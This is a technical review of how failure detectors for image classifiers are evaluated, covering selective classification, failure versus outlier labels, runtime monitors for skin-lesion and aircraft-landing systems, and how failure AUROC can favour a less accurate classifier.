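# How failure detection in image classification is evaluated, and where the reported metrics depart from use

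## Failure detection and the fields that study it

Failure detection in image classification is the task of flagging a classifier's wrong predictions so that a system can withhold them or pass them to a person. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns every image to one class from a fixed list, even if the image is blurred or strange. A failure detector gives each prediction a confidence score, a number that should be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong, and flags the predictions with low scores.

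Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, trained several classifiers to separate malignant from non-malignant skin lesions, using pictures that many clinics had contributed to the public ISIC Archive. Their most consistent performer was a deep ensemble, which averages the class probabilities from five separately trained networks to make a prediction. It misclassified 7.4 percent of 5,920 test images. Koole and colleagues then ranked the images by the uncertainty in the averaged probabilities and set aside the most uncertain fifth, as a clinic might for a dermatologist. The error rate on the remaining images was 2.5 percent. No clinician reviewed the images set aside, so these figures don't measure the combined accuracy of the classifier and a dermatologist.

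### Accepting, rejecting and silent failures

The rule behind such a referral is short. Let m be the classifier, x an image and g the confidence score. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold τ, and Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, write the rest as:

accept m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ; otherwise reject it.

Rejection can mean a referral, a second photograph or no answer. A wrong prediction that the system accepts is a silent failure, because nothing warns the doctor or patient who relies on it.

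Two facts about each test image now matter: whether the prediction was right, and whether the system accepted it. For the skin-lesion ensemble, the published percentages give these counts, correct to within a few images:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,618 | 864 | 5,482 |
| Wrong | 118 | 320 | 438 |
| Total | 4,736 | 1,184 | 5,920 |

Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, here 4,736 / 5,920, or 80 percent. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, here 118 / 4,736, or 2.5 percent. In the table, the doctor receives 320 of the 438 errors, along with 864 lesions that the classifier labeled correctly, or 2.7 needless referrals for each error caught. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have caught only about 88 errors and left the selective risk at 7.4 percent.

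Raising the threshold τ lowers coverage. It usually lowers selective risk too, but this is not guaranteed, because a stricter threshold can remove correct predictions while confident errors remain. Koole and colleagues found such errors on lesions that nearly all their methods misclassified, where measured uncertainty dipped and overconfidence peaked. Referral by uncertainty catches ambiguous lesions but tends to miss the misleading ones.

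Terminology for the four cells varies. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats a correct prediction as the positive case, so an accepted error is a false positive. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) treats a failure as the positive case, so the same accepted error is a false negative. A reader who compares false positive rates across papers first has to check which case each paper treats as positive.

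### The ROC curve and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve extends the skin-lesion table from one threshold to all of them. With right predictions as the positive case, the vertical axis shows the true positive rate, which is the share of right predictions that the system accepts. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts. The table gives one point on the curve, where the system accepts 84 percent of right predictions (4,618 / 5,482) and 27 percent of wrong ones (118 / 438). The curve runs from the corner where both rates are zero, at a threshold high enough to reject everything, to the corner where both are 100 percent, at a threshold low enough to accept everything.

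AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct predictions have scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.60. The correct prediction scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Koole and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.889 for the skin-lesion ensemble, so in about 89% of pairs of one correctly classified and one misclassified lesion, the correctly classified one has the higher confidence.

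This calculation uses only the order of the scores. Koole and colleagues computed AUROC from prediction confidence but ranked lesions for referral by entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, the choice makes no difference, because entropy falls whenever the larger probability rises.

AUROC can be computed for any division of examples into two groups. The failure AUROC compares right and wrong predictions, while the outlier AUROC compares images from inside and outside the training distribution. The two can differ greatly for the same confidence score.

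### From reading machines to the softmax baseline

The reject option predates deep learning by half a century. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and could decline to read a damaged one. Chow regarded undetected errors as the most serious consideration in designing such a machine. Chow proved that, for any given rejection rate, the machine makes the fewest errors if it calculates the probability of each character given the scanned signal and accepts the most probable one only when its probability reaches a fixed constant. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true statistics of the characters and of the printing noise.

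El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification for classification with a reject option. They defined coverage and risk as above and called the tension between them the risk-coverage trade-off. Their theorems concern an idealised setting in which some classifier available to the learner makes no errors. They showed that even in this setting, a learner that must guarantee zero error may, in bad cases, have to reject every input.

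Designers of neural networks do not know the true probabilities that Chow's rule needs, but their networks produce numbers that look like them. A network computes one raw number z for each class, and the softmax function converts these into positive values that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax converts raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax baseline uses the largest, 0.67, as the confidence score. It applies Chow's rule with the network's output in place of the true probability, and it needs nothing beyond the classifier itself.

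The substitution is rough. In this example, raising the top raw number from 2 to 3 lifts the score from 0.67 to 0.84 because of the exponential. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 percent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the paper's classifier erred on about 5 percent of test images, and its wrong predictions had an average probability of 80 percent. The scores are misleading if read as literal probabilities, but they did well at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, with a failure AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and on which the error rate was 20.7 percent.

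Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the same score on a second task, telling test images from images from another dataset. When the other dataset consisted of photographs of scenes, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting outliers. Later researchers mostly studied the two tasks separately.

### Four fields and their protocols

Four research fields build confidence scores that could drive a referral system. Jaeger and colleagues set their protocols side by side, and the main differences are these:

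| Field | Stated purpose | Usual test images | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Separate right from wrong predictions | Images like the training data | Failure AUROC |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Catch inputs unlike the training data, often as a guard against errors | Images like the training data mixed with images of new classes | Outlier AUROC |
| Selective classification | Lower the error rate by rejecting some inputs | Images like the training data | Selective risk at a set coverage, or the reverse |
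| Predictive uncertainty quantification | Attach meaningful confidence values to predictions | Images like the training data, sometimes corrupted | Negative log-likelihood, Brier score |

Misclassification detection matters because, in most deployments, the majority of inputs resemble the training data, and every classifier makes errors even on those, as Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) point out in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. They compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, reporting AUROC and the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80 percent.

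*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) motivates out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by noting that people who deploy a network often have very little control over its inputs, and that networks can give confident answers to irrelevant or unrecognisable images. Its method, ODIN, widens the gap in softmax scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel had found between in-distribution and OOD images. The usual test in this field labels each image as an inlier or an outlier and ignores the classifier's answer, a choice that critics dispute.

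Selective classification comes closest to how a clinic would state its needs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The first sets the highest tolerable selective risk and maximises coverage, while the second sets the lowest tolerable coverage and minimises selective risk. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) addressed the first version on CIFAR-10 with a network whose overall error rate was about 6.5 percent. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold on the softmax score and tested it on a similar number. With a 2 percent error target, the system accepted 84.7 percent of the test images and misclassified 1.5 percent of those. Tightening the target to 1 percent reduced coverage to 78.6 percent. Their procedure guarantees, with 99.9 percent probability,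 that the error rate stays within the target, provided that future images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

Researchers in predictive uncertainty quantification want the probabilities themselves to be informative, and they evaluate them with negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a two-class lesion image, a probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.11 and a Brier score of 0.02. A probability of 0.1 on the true class gives 2.30 and 1.62. Both metrics need a full set of class probabilities, so they cannot evaluate a confidence score based on, for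 example, an image's distance from the training examples.

Both also mix ranking with calibration, the match between stated probability and observed accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues separated these in a simulation of two models with identical predictions on 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right, while the second's ranked the cases in the same order but always lay between 0.9 and 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, yet both had a failure AUROC of 0.82. The overconfident model is just as useful for referral once someone sets the threshold on its compressed scale, but a patient who reads its "95 percent" as a probability would be misled.

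### Where wrong predictions come from

Some errors occur on images just like those in the training data. A melanoma and a benign mole can look nearly identical, and a classifier may confuse them even when the camera, clinic and patient group are the same as in training.

Under covariate shift, the images change but still belong to the known classes. Bungert and colleagues produced one form of it by brightening pictures of skin lesions. This made a malignant lesion look lighter and smoother, like a benign one, and the classifier misclassified it with high confidence, a silent failure. Images from a new clinic can have a similar effect. When they excluded one cancer centre's images from training, the classifier made confident errors on some of that centre's malignant lesions, which were smaller, brighter and rounder than those it had learned from. They also excluded whole lesion subtypes, such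 as actinic keratosis, that still belonged to the known class "malignant".

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, developed a four-class system on two established skin-lesion collections and then tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, fell from 74.3 to 54.9 percent, and coverage under its acceptance rule also got worse.

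In new-class shift, images belong to none of the known classes, so any class the system accepts for them is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical classifier whose only classes are apes and bears. A meerkat would be a near new-class shift, because it is another animal in a similar kind of picture, while a photograph of a house number would be a far one, because the whole context has changed. For a skin-lesion classifier, the near case is a disease missing from its list. When Shakir and colleagues tested their system on such diseases, it separated them only weakly from the known ones.

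At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023, Jaeger and colleagues argued that the four fields share the stated aim of catching a classifier's wrong predictions in use, but that their separate metrics prevent many of the relevant methods from being compared. They also argued that most of the tests leave out covariate shift, and that in OOD detection a confidence score is evaluated on how well it detects foreign images, even when its developers say they want to detect errors. If they are right, a confidence score can rank first in its own field and still let more wrong predictions through in a clinic than a rival that the field never tested.

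## Wrong predictions versus unfamiliar inputs

Anyone who tests a failure detector needs a label on each test image to mark the ones it should flag. Researchers use two such labels. Let x be an image, y its true class and m(x) the class that the classifier predicts. The failure label is

y_f(x) = 1 if m(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0,

and the outlier label is

y_out(x) = 1 if x comes from outside the training distribution, otherwise 0.

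Only the failure label depends on the classifier m. If a developer retrains m, some failure labels change because m makes different mistakes, but all the outlier labels stay the same.

### Where the two labels disagree

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10 in steps and ran them through a ResNet-34, a common type of image network. Accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 percent. If brightened photographs count as outliers, their examples fill all four combinations of the labels:

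| Image | Prediction | Failure label | Outlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph of a cat | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Original photograph of a frog | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Cat at the strongest brightening | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Ship at the strongest brightening | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

A detector meant to prevent silent failures should accept both cats and reject the frog and the ship. Outlier AUROC compares the scores of familiar images with those of outliers, so it rises if the detector scores the misclassified frog higher or the brightened cat lower. A researcher who tunes a score for outlier AUROC therefore has an incentive to accept wrong predictions on familiar images and reject correct ones on changed images.

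Failure labels and outlier labels can disagree on many images. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 original photographs and the same 10,000 at the second brightness level, where accuracy was 80.4 percent. The network gets 630 originals wrong and 8,040 brightened images right, so the labels disagree on 8,670 of the 20,000 images. A perfect failure detector, which gives every right prediction a score of 1 and every wrong one a score of 0, has a failure AUROC of 1 but an outlier AUROC of only 0.57. A perfect outlier detector has an outlier AUROC of 1 but a failure AUROC of 0.65, because it accepts all 630 errors on the originals and rejects every brightened image, including the 8,040 that the network gets right.

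Under new-class shift, every outlier is also a failure, because no prediction on an unknown class can be right. This removes the half of the conflict shown by the brightened cat, where an outlier is classified correctly. The other half remains, because the classifier can still get a familiar input wrong, as it did with the frog.

### The argument for the failure label

Jaeger and colleagues argue from three premises:

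1. Most work on OOD detection comes with a trained classifier, and its authors say that they want to catch that classifier's failures.
2. They then test their detectors on the outlier label, which measures something else.
3. Under covariate shift, "outlier" has no clear boundary.

"A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification" concludes that when the goal is to detect a particular classifier's wrong predictions, researchers should judge a confidence score on that classifier's failures.

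They cite six papers for the premise about purpose, including those that introduced the softmax baseline and ODIN. These are only a sample of the field. The premise about measurement follows from the definitions, but they alone don't show how much the choice of label matters in practice.

The premise about the boundary between inliers and outliers rests on examples. Jaeger and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of apes and bears that might be given an image of an ape from a breed missing from its training data. People would disagree about whether this ape is an outlier. "Inlier" is similarly unclear, because someone has to decide how much variation still counts as ordinary.

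At the second brightness level, the network tested by Guérin and colleagues still classified four out of five images correctly, and they see no objective reason to call those images either familiar or foreign. They also cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional data such as images, even ordinary test examples almost never fall between the training examples. On a strict reading, then, only the training images are certainly inside the distribution. Another group asked two people to label outliers for a benchmark and kept the images on which both agreed, but the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network is likely to misclassify. Guérin and colleagues offer one unambiguous definition, under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition depends on the classifier,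 and it applies only to sets, so it doesn't determine whether a single image is out-of-distribution.

Jaeger and colleagues make an exception to their rule when a researcher wants to report performance on new-class shift specifically. They propose leaving misclassified familiar images out of that test, because counting them as failures would blur the focus on new classes, and counting them as inliers would reward a detector for accepting them. Errors on familiar images then need a separate test. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current metrics still largely treat misclassified familiar images and new-class images separately.

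### What a perfect outlier detector misses

Guérin and colleagues come to the problem from safety engineering, where a runtime monitor is a component that rejects unsafe outputs while a system is running. They define the model scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. Out-of-model-scope detection is the task of rejecting everything outside this set. An image is outside the model scope exactly when its failure label is 1, so for a classifier this is failure detection under another name. They regard OOD detection as a proxy for it, based on the belief that a network knows what its training data contain. The proxy can fail in two ways. A monitor that rejects a changed image which the network classifies correctly makes the system less available, and a monitor that accepts a familiar image which the network gets wrong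 makes it less safe.

Their experiments used three sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They paired each with nine sets of outliers. Three contained new classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

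Guérin and colleagues used the known outlier labels to simulate a detector that rejected every outlier and accepted every familiar image, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. Over the 18 new-class scenarios, the median share of errors caught was below 93 percent, and the missed errors were all on familiar images. The detector caught a smaller share for covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

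The 93 percent figure depends on the mix of images. A network with 93.7 percent accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If testers add 10,000 images of new classes, the perfect outlier detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94 percent. If they add only 100, it catches 100 of 730, or 14 percent. When new classes are rare, even perfect outlier detection would miss most errors.

Guérin and colleagues also tested whether the outlier label at least identifies the best monitor. They compared six real monitors in pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method beats another consistently across scenarios. The winners under the outlier label differed from those under the failure label. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the internal features that a network computes for its training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It clearly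 caught the largest share of errors, but the test did not show the same advantage when it counted outliers instead. The benefit of ReAct, which clips extreme feature values before a monitor computes its score, was also easier to see under the failure label.

The comparison by Guérin and colleagues has two limits. For monitors that needed a threshold, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances errors caught against false alarms. This requires labels that a deployed system does not have. They also published p-values for each pair, which show that the orderings differ but not how many more errors a team would miss by choosing a monitor based on the outlier label.

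The choice of label also affects how engineers build monitors. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, as examples of safe inputs. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that treats these as safe learns to accept errors. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 percent. Precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, stayed at 68 percent after rounding, although a statistical test detected a slight fall. The gain in errors caught is small but consistent, and leaving the images out takes almost no extra work.

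*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which concerns classifiers that combine several kinds of data, cites three studies in which methods optimised for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection generally did worse at detecting failures.

### Detectors that fail at recognising shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint. It accepts detecting shift as a legitimate goal but argues that the usual detectors are badly suited to it. Most detectors rely on a classifier trained only on the known classes. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what a dog looks like, and if a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

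One family of detectors uses features, the list of numbers e(x) that a network computes just before its class scores. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ describes how features vary around those averages. A large distance means that the features are unusual, but a foreign image can have ordinary features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95 percent accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

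To find out how much of this error any detector could avoid, Li and colleagues took four other networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar images and outliers. Training on outliers gave this "oracle" an unfair advantage, but it still could not fully separate the harder outliers from familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but a linear classifier cannot establish that, because a nonlinear one might find differences it misses.

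A second oracle, which kept only the feature directions that best separated a particular outlier set, helped to explain the rest of the error. It raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so a developer who does not know which outliers the model will encounter cannot choose the directions in advance.

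The other family, which includes the softmax baseline, uses the classifier's uncertainty about the class. A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images too, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one acceptable label. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier can also be confident about outliers. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the thousand classes, uncertainty scores did about as well as chance.

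Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on three outlier sets, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The softmax baseline accepted 66.5 percent of outliers on average. Larger networks accepted fewer outliers. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand in ImageNet-1K, the share fell from 83.2 percent for a small network to 56.2 percent for the largest, which was trained on internet-scale data.

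They also tried the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine features with uncertainty | Helped some networks on textures, with no consistent gain on the other outlier sets |
| Train the classifier to be uncertain on sample outliers | Improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10 percent |
| Add an "anything else" class | With cups and skyscrapers as training examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice |
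| Use larger networks and more data | Helped slowly; on ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC for the largest network was still below 0.95 |

Bayesian methods and ensembles try to measure a more relevant kind of uncertainty, about which network parameters are right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks with more training data, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. In a small demonstration with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as training data increased, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

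Deciding whether an image is an outlier requires the ratio of its probability among outliers to its probability among familiar images. Generative models seem more direct because they estimate the second probability, but they don't provide the first. Li and colleagues show why this matters using a single measurement instead of an image. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data is centred on 0 and ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left describes the data very poorly, but it ranks smaller values as more familiar and reaches 0.92.

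### How far the critics disagree

Critics disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar but ambiguous image, such as an ImageNet picture that shows several objects. Li and colleagues count such a flag as a false alarm because the picture comes from the training distribution. For Jaeger and Guérin, it depends on whether the classifier mislabelled the picture. A classifier that must choose one label for several objects may well choose wrongly, and a user would then want the alarm. The softmax baseline can therefore be poor at recognising distribution shift but useful for detecting failures.

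The confident mistake on a dog counts against a detector under either view, because an image of an unknown class is both an outlier and a failure. The 66.5 percent of outliers that the softmax baseline accepted would all be silent failures in use. Li and colleagues also nearly agree with the other critics about covariate shift. They point out that users often want a network to handle noisy images or images from a new hospital's scanner rather than flag them, and that designers build networks to give stable answers under such changes. A detector that relies on unstable answers therefore conflicts with this design goal.

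The two groups differ more in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Guérin and colleagues would keep most existing detectors and change the label they are tested against. Li and colleagues want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They don't supply such a method, and their results suggest that it would need some knowledge of which outliers to expect.

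### The case for detecting outliers in its own right

Some detectors have no classifier behind them. A camera system on a production line might learn what normal parts look like and flag anything else, without sorting the parts into classes. It makes no class prediction that could be wrong, so there is no failure label. Jaeger and colleagues concede this for anomaly detection, the field that studies such problems. This exception limits the premise about the purpose of detection, but it does not affect their conclusion for systems with a classifier.

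Another reply is that a right answer on an unfamiliar image may be luck, in which case a cautious system should reject the brightened cat after all. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this concern for aircraft in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They argue that results on a finite test set may reveal little about inputs that the set does not cover, and that it is hard to tell by testing alone whether a network has learned a general rule or relies on an accidental cue.

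The worry that correct predictions are luck is weaker for a whole group of images than for a single one. Guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent accuracy, so luck does not explain the 80.4 percent at the second brightness level. That result does not guarantee accuracy in fog or with a dirty lens, and it does not justify accepting the misclassified frog.

Safety engineers have another reason to look for unfamiliar inputs. They specify in advance the conditions under which a system may operate, and they check those conditions separately from the system's answers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls these conditions the operational design domain in its machine learning guidance. They include limits on environment, geography and time of day.

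This practice challenges the premise about purpose, because it aims to keep a system within the conditions it was designed for, whether or not it would have erred outside them. It also weakens the premise about the boundary, because engineers can specify a boundary even though nobody can discover one in the images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) do so in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for a network that finds the runway in landing images. Among other limits, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees. They accept that the network may give correct answers outside those limits and consider it reasonable to rule them out.

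They combined three monitors. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor checked whether simple image properties, such as brightness, were within the range seen in training. The third, an out-of-model-scope monitor, examined the network's internal features. Dario and colleagues do not count this kind of monitor as an OOD monitor, because its alarm could come from a strange image or from the network making an error on a normal one. Their reasoning is close to Li and colleagues' diagnosis, but Dario and colleagues respond by judging such monitors on how well they detect wrong predictions.

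On 2,212 simulated test images, the network made an error on 20.2 percent. The results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the published figures:

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected, share of all images | Right but rejected, share of all images | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
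| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20 percent in the last column, so the operating-domain and OOD monitors barely beat chance at detecting failures on these images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors caught largely different errors, so together they stopped nearly half of the errors. They also say that the monitors still reject too many correct predictions for safety-critical use.

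On images corrupted at the middle of three brightness levels, the network was wrong 45.1 percent of the time. The OOD monitor caught nearly all of these errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught fewer than a third. But the OOD monitor rejected 98 percent of the images, including almost every one the network had classified correctly. Dario and colleagues find that acceptable because such images are rare in practice. They suggest that a monitor built on the network's own features is more sensitive to disturbances that affect the network, which is a reason to put an independent check in front of it.

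These results support including an outlier detector in the system. They give less support to judging a monitor by how well it detects outliers, because Dario and colleagues scored all three monitors by whether the network was wrong.

Valentin and colleagues also use the term out-of-model-scope detection, but for something different. They note that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a network's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, and they built a monitor for the last of these. It breaks the network's features into 512 recurring components and checks for 34 of them, most of which respond to task-relevant structure such as runway edges and markings. They report an AUROC of 0.96, but the label in their test recorded whether the runway was in the picture, not whether the network had located it correctly. If the runway is out of the frame, any answer is wrong,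 as with an unknown class. The result therefore shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not that it can detect when the network misplaces a visible one.

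## What AUROC leaves out when the classifier changes

Failure AUROC considers every pair of one right and one wrong prediction, and is the share of these pairs in which the right prediction has the higher score. Because it is a share, it does not reflect how many errors the classifier makes. A classifier that gets half its images wrong can still reach a failure AUROC of 1 if every wrong prediction scores lower than every right one.

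This causes no trouble while the classifier stays the same, but many methods for producing better confidence scores also change the classifier. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training, running each image through the network many times and averaging the class probabilities. The class with the highest average probability can differ from the one an ordinary run would pick, so some predictions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A new training loss has a similar effect because it produces a different network. Two methods tested on the same images can therefore have different failure labels.

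Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that failure AUROCs from different models are not comparable, because "every model induces its own binary classification problem". They accepted the metric for judging a single model, and for many tests of out-of-distribution detection, where the outlier label is the same for every model. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) repeats the objection almost word for word.

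Jaeger and colleagues point out that, because of the resulting bias, a method that makes the classifier worse gets a higher failure AUROC if the additional errors are easy to detect.

### A worse classifier with a higher AUROC

Suppose two systems give the same confidence scores to the same 1,000 images. The table lists the images from lowest to highest confidence:

| Position from the bottom | First system | Second system |
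|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Right | Wrong |
| 51–95 | Right | Right |
| 96–145 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 146–1,000 | Right | Right |

The first system gets 950 images right and 50 wrong, which gives 47,500 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Each wrong prediction ranks above 95 right ones, so 4,750 pairs, or 10 percent, are in the wrong order and the failure AUROC is 0.90.

The second system also gets the 50 lowest-ranked images wrong, so its accuracy is 90 percent instead of 95. Its 900 right and 100 wrong predictions make 90,000 pairs. The new errors rank below every right prediction, so all their pairs are in the right order. Each old error now ranks above only 45 right predictions, so 2,250 pairs, or 2.5 percent, are in the wrong order. The failure AUROC rises to 0.975.

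If a clinic rejects the lowest 5 percent, both systems accept the same 950 images and make the same 50 errors on them. If it rejects more, the two systems still match in which images they accept and which errors they make. If it rejects less, the second system lets more errors through, up to 50 more when the clinic accepts everything. The second system therefore never lets fewer errors through than the first, despite its higher AUROC. AUGRC, which averages accepted errors as a share of all images over every rejection level, ranks the systems correctly, at 0.0060 for the first and 0.00725 for the second (lower is better).

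The second system might even look better to the doctor who reviews the rejected images. At 5 percent rejection, all 50 of its referrals are images the classifier got wrong, while all 50 from the first system are false alarms. But if the doctor makes no errors, 50 mistakes remain among the 1,000 images with either system. The second system's referrals are more accurate only because its classifier made the mistakes that the doctor corrects.

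### ConfidNet against Monte Carlo dropout

A published comparison shows a milder version of this effect. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a small network that estimates how far to trust a classifier. ConfidNet aims to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, whereas the softmax baseline uses the probability of the predicted class. If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the prediction is correct. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong, and between those values it can be either.

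Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so ConfidNet has to learn to estimate this probability. Corbière and colleagues first trained the classifier and froze it, then trained ConfidNet on the classifier's features, using the training images, whose true classes they knew. Finally, they adjusted the layers that compute the features, working on a separate copy so that the classifier's predictions stayed the same.

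ConfidNet had a slightly higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, with 0.9212 against 0.9208 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8628 against 0.8609 on CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a somewhat different network and training recipe, and also measured AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all rejection levels. These are their averages over five training runs:

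| | CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | CIFAR-10, dropout | CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | CIFAR-100, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 94.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.32 | 5.23 | 72.7 | 67.0 |

ConfidNet again had the higher failure AUROC on both datasets, but dropout had the lower AURC. On CIFAR-100, the dropout classifier made about 200 fewer errors on 9,000 test images, which more than made up for its weaker ranking. On CIFAR-10 it made only about 18 fewer, and the difference in AURC was less than 2 percent.

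Jaeger and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the effect of dropout on training. But they also trained ConfidNet's classifier with dropout on these two datasets, which suggests that averaging at prediction time matters more.

The result also depends on the confidence score taken from the dropout runs. The figures above use the largest averaged class probability, but Corbière and colleagues had used the entropy of the averaged probabilities. With entropy, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AURC of 5.43 on CIFAR-10, worse than ConfidNet's, and 72.4 on CIFAR-100, about the same as ConfidNet's. On CIFAR-100, dropout's gain in accuracy roughly offset its much lower failure AUROC (0.856 against 0.889). Failure AUROC can therefore hide a difference that matters, but these results do not show that dropout is clearly better than ConfidNet.

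### Average precision for errors

Corbière and colleagues relied mainly on another metric, the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class. Researchers usually approximate it by average precision. They rank the predictions from least to most confident, calculate at each wrong prediction the share of predictions up to and including it that were wrong, and average these shares. If the ranked predictions are wrong, right, wrong and right, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

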